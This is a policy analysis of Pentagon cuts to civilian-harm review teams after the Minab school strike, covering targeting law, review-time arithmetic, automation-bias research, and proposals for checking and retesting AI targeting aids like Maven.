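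Current and former officials told Rose and Allam that Hegseth considered the focus on civilian security "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". Publicly, the Pentagon said it was reassessing the structure of these offices and would move their functions into the combat commands, according to natoaktual.cz. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that restructuring explained some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). A plan to move these functions into the combat commands is hard to reconcile with the cut at Central Command, whose team already worked inside one.

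The DoD Inspector General found that offices had stopped funding the programme and reassigned staff, although Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026. The Inspector General warned that the Pentagon might no longer be complying with its own policy and asked for a plan to meet the legal requirements. Under Secretary Elbridge Colby saw no need for a plan, arguing that the Center still had full-time staff and that both the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Inspector General replied that employing a few people at the Center is not enough, because the law assigns it specific tasks.

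### Would a review have caught the Minab error?

No civilian-harm team member reviewed the school in Minab before the strike. Officials involved in the internal investigation blamed both the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. More staff would therefore not have helped unless commanders had also consulted the team. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

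A team that used public sources to map the area around the naval base would probably have found the school, and might then have noticed that its position matched a target. If the team had relied on the no-strike list, it could have missed the school for the same reason planners missed the Chinese embassy in 1999.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials as saying that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. This is informed opinion, but nobody has measured the effect. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and measure what the programme achieved, and the Pentagon disagreed. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in 2025, according to *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon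 says* (CBS News, 2026), but this count can't show the programme's effect either, because the military also changed where and how often it attacked.

The programme had weaknesses before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General found that offices struggled to hire qualified people and that a planned database of civilian-harm incidents was unusable when staff tested it. Only three of ten commands could show that they had at least partly included the civilian environment in their plans. The Joint Staff had not standardised how confident officers must be in the intelligence before they treat a target as positively identified, so one officer might approve a target on evidence that another would reject.

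The military has turned to AI for some of the remaining work. According to Turse, the Center is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays his reporting, adds that service members use Maven and another system, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment. This could help a small team search more sources. But if Maven relies on the target database for a building's use, its assessment will repeat any outdated label, and the review will no longer check the database independently.

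### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on all states through custom. If there is doubt about whether a place such as a school has a military use, attackers must presume that it is civilian. That presumption offers little protection when planners rely on an old record and see no reason to doubt that the place is military.

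What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security's legal analysis of Minab argues that this standard still requires reasonably current data. It finds the strike hard to reconcile with that requirement, because the school was a fixed site and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. The United States also gives weight to a commander's reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military, so a central question is whether it was reasonable to trust the old record.

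The United States chose when to begin the war, which weakens any defence based on lack of time. A defence based on lack of staff would have a similar problem, because if "feasible" meant only what the remaining reviewers could manage, a military could reduce its legal duty by dismissing reviewers.

According to the Los Angeles Times, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September 2026 that the United States had breached its duty to verify the target in Minab, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission also examined a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

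The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. When the Los Angeles Times asked about the strike, a senior administration official cited the continuing investigation and said that "the United States does not target civilians". That statement denies deliberate attacks on civilians but does not address the mission's finding that the military failed to verify the target.

Just Security's analysis, written before the mission reported, doubted that the strike was a war crime, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to know that the building was a school. It described a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law as more realistic, since prosecutors would need to prove only negligence. CNN's account of commanders disregarding alerts about old data, if correct, gives the mission's conclusion some support, but no public evidence shows that any of the alerts mentioned a school.

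### The military case for speed

Before the war, Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Destroying a launcher early prevents it from firing at American bases. Mail.ru's *Atlantic узнал о планах Пентагона сменить политику после удара по школе*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that Iranian attacks killed at least 18 American service members. Extra days of checking targets just before a war can also lose the attacker the advantage of surprise and give the other side time to hide its weapons.

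This argument is strong for missile launchers, aircraft and ships, which can move or attack. It is weaker for a building that has stood for years, because staff can check it long before a war or leave it until the second day. Some fixed sites are still urgent, such as a command post about to direct an attack.

Careful review can also make an attack more effective. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the DoD Inspector General that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties to deal with the consequences.

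### How much time each target gets

The number of reviewers limits how many targets a command can check properly. If 20 reviewers work 12 hours a day for three days before a war, they have 720 hours in total. That allows about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, the number struck in Iran on the first day of the war. If each target goes through five stages of review, each stage gets less than 9 minutes.

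These figures are illustrative, and staff would have reviewed many real targets earlier. On the same schedule, Central Command's former civilian-harm team of ten would have had about 22 minutes per target, and its one remaining member would have had about 2 minutes.

A reviewer with 43 minutes might compare an old image with a new one, search a public map and call someone who knows the city. In 9 minutes, the same reviewer could do little more than read the file and confirm it is complete. Splitting the work into more stages can therefore make a review look more thorough while leaving nobody enough time to question the record.

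Reviewers could also spend the available time on fewer targets. In the earlier example of automated re-checking, software flagged 154 of 1,000 records as possibly outdated. The 20 reviewers could spend more than four and a half hours on each, but they would miss any outdated record that the software had not flagged.

### Why five checks can miss the same error

If five checks each miss 20 percent of errors independently, about 0.03 percent of errors (0.2⁵) get past all five. But the reviewers may all miss an error if they read the same wrong record.

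Real checks probably fall in between. Suppose 10 percent of errors are in a record that every reviewer uses, and nobody can detect them from that record alone. Each check still misses 20 percent of the other errors. For the last row, suppose also that one reviewer uses a separate source and catches 80 percent of all errors, including those in the shared record.

| Checks | Missed if all errors are independent | Missed if 10% are in a shared record |
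|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 28% |
| Two | 4% | 13.6% |
| Five | 0.03% | 10.03% |
| Five, one with a separate source | 0.03% | 2.03% |

Even a hundred checks of the same record would miss 10 percent of the errors. Giving one of five reviewers a separate source reduces the share missed by about four-fifths without adding staff. When records are outdated, the share of errors that every check of the same record misses may be much larger than 10 percent, because so many offices depend on one database. If it were 100 percent, five ordinary checks would miss every error, while giving one of the five reviewers a separate source would reduce the share missed to 20 percent.

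### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students carry out tasks in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, usually correctly. The instruments were always right, so a student who checked them could catch the aid's mistakes.

When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

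The first result resembles what officials described at Central Command, where some staff expected Maven to flag old information. In the experiment, people with an aid monitored the instruments less carefully, so when it gave no alert they missed events that people without it noticed. But the participants were students watching simple gauges, and the effect may be much larger or smaller for trained officers reviewing targets.

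Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make officers more trusting without teaching them when the system fails. However, the participants were members of the public, and their answers did not put lives at risk.

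The civilian-harm programme included training against such errors. The Army reopened a school for red teams in 2023 but later stopped funding the red-team instructors. The Joint Special Operations Command added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. The DoD Inspector General gives no figures showing whether either kind of training reduced mistakes.

### A separate source and a limit on targets

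The table supports a rule that one reviewer must confirm a building's use without relying on the target database. That person could check recent images or public listings, or ask somebody who knows the place. The reviewer should form a view before seeing the recorded classification, because someone who has just read "naval facility" may look for evidence that confirms it. Withholding Maven's ranking until then would also reduce automation bias.

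Some sites, particularly those inside closed military areas, have no separate source of information. The reviewer should then record that nobody has independently confirmed the building's use, and the commander can decide whether the target is important enough to attack anyway. No published trial shows how many errors such a rule would catch in wartime.

A cap on targets per reviewer would keep the separate check from becoming a formality. If each target took an hour to check, the 20 reviewers in the example could clear 720 in three days. A commander who wanted 1,000 would have to choose explicitly between finding eight more reviewers, starting earlier and postponing 280 strikes. Without a cap, the commander can approve all 1,000 and leave the reviewers to hurry.

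A single cap for every kind of target would be crude, because a runway takes minutes to confirm and a city office may take a day. The limit should be set in hours of work. Commanders would also need an exception for a launcher about to fire. A cap cannot guarantee a good check, because a reviewer can spend an hour reading the same wrong file.

### Showing data age and retesting the software

Verification dates could also help a commander who approves a whole list of targets and is unlikely to open every file. The approval page could show, for example, that in the past five years nobody had confirmed the current use of 310 of the 1,000 targets.

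AI systems also need new tests when conditions change. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt, and further tests after a system changes, including through machine learning.

A rule that requires retesting only when the system changes would miss failures like those of Maven's image recognition in snow, so a new season, region or sensor should also require a new test. The directive is primarily about weapons, and it is less clear how far it applies to software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people. An outdated recommendation can kill as many people as a malfunctioning weapon, which is a good reason to test both.

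The tests should include the people who use the software. Skitka and colleagues found that students with a fairly reliable aid did worse on some events than students with none, which a test of the aid alone would not have shown. The military could give trained reviewers a set of targets containing known errors, let half of them use Maven, and compare how many errors each group finds and how long it takes.

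### Congress and the possible return of the teams

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The time calculation supports this concern, since an officer with a few minutes and one file can approve a target but cannot verify it.

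Congress has so far done more to preserve the civilian-harm programme than to regulate AI reviews. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center of Excellence, but the law remains in force. The Intercept (2026) reports that in July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers told Hegseth the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties.

Funding is another obstacle. According to Just Security, Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, though the Pentagon had earlier estimated that the action plan needed $72.8 million. The Pentagon's 2027 request appears to include nothing for the programme. The article urges Congress to use the 2027 defence bills to fund specific posts and require a civilian-harm official at every operational command. These measures would bring back some reviewers but would not guarantee them a separate source of information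 or enough time to check each target.

The Pentagon is considering restoring up to half of the staff it cut, according to Mail.ru's summary of The Atlantic. After a 90 percent cut, that would bring the teams back to at most 55 percent of their former size. If Central Command received a proportional share, it would have five or six people, which would allow about 12 minutes for each of 1,000 targets on the three-day schedule.
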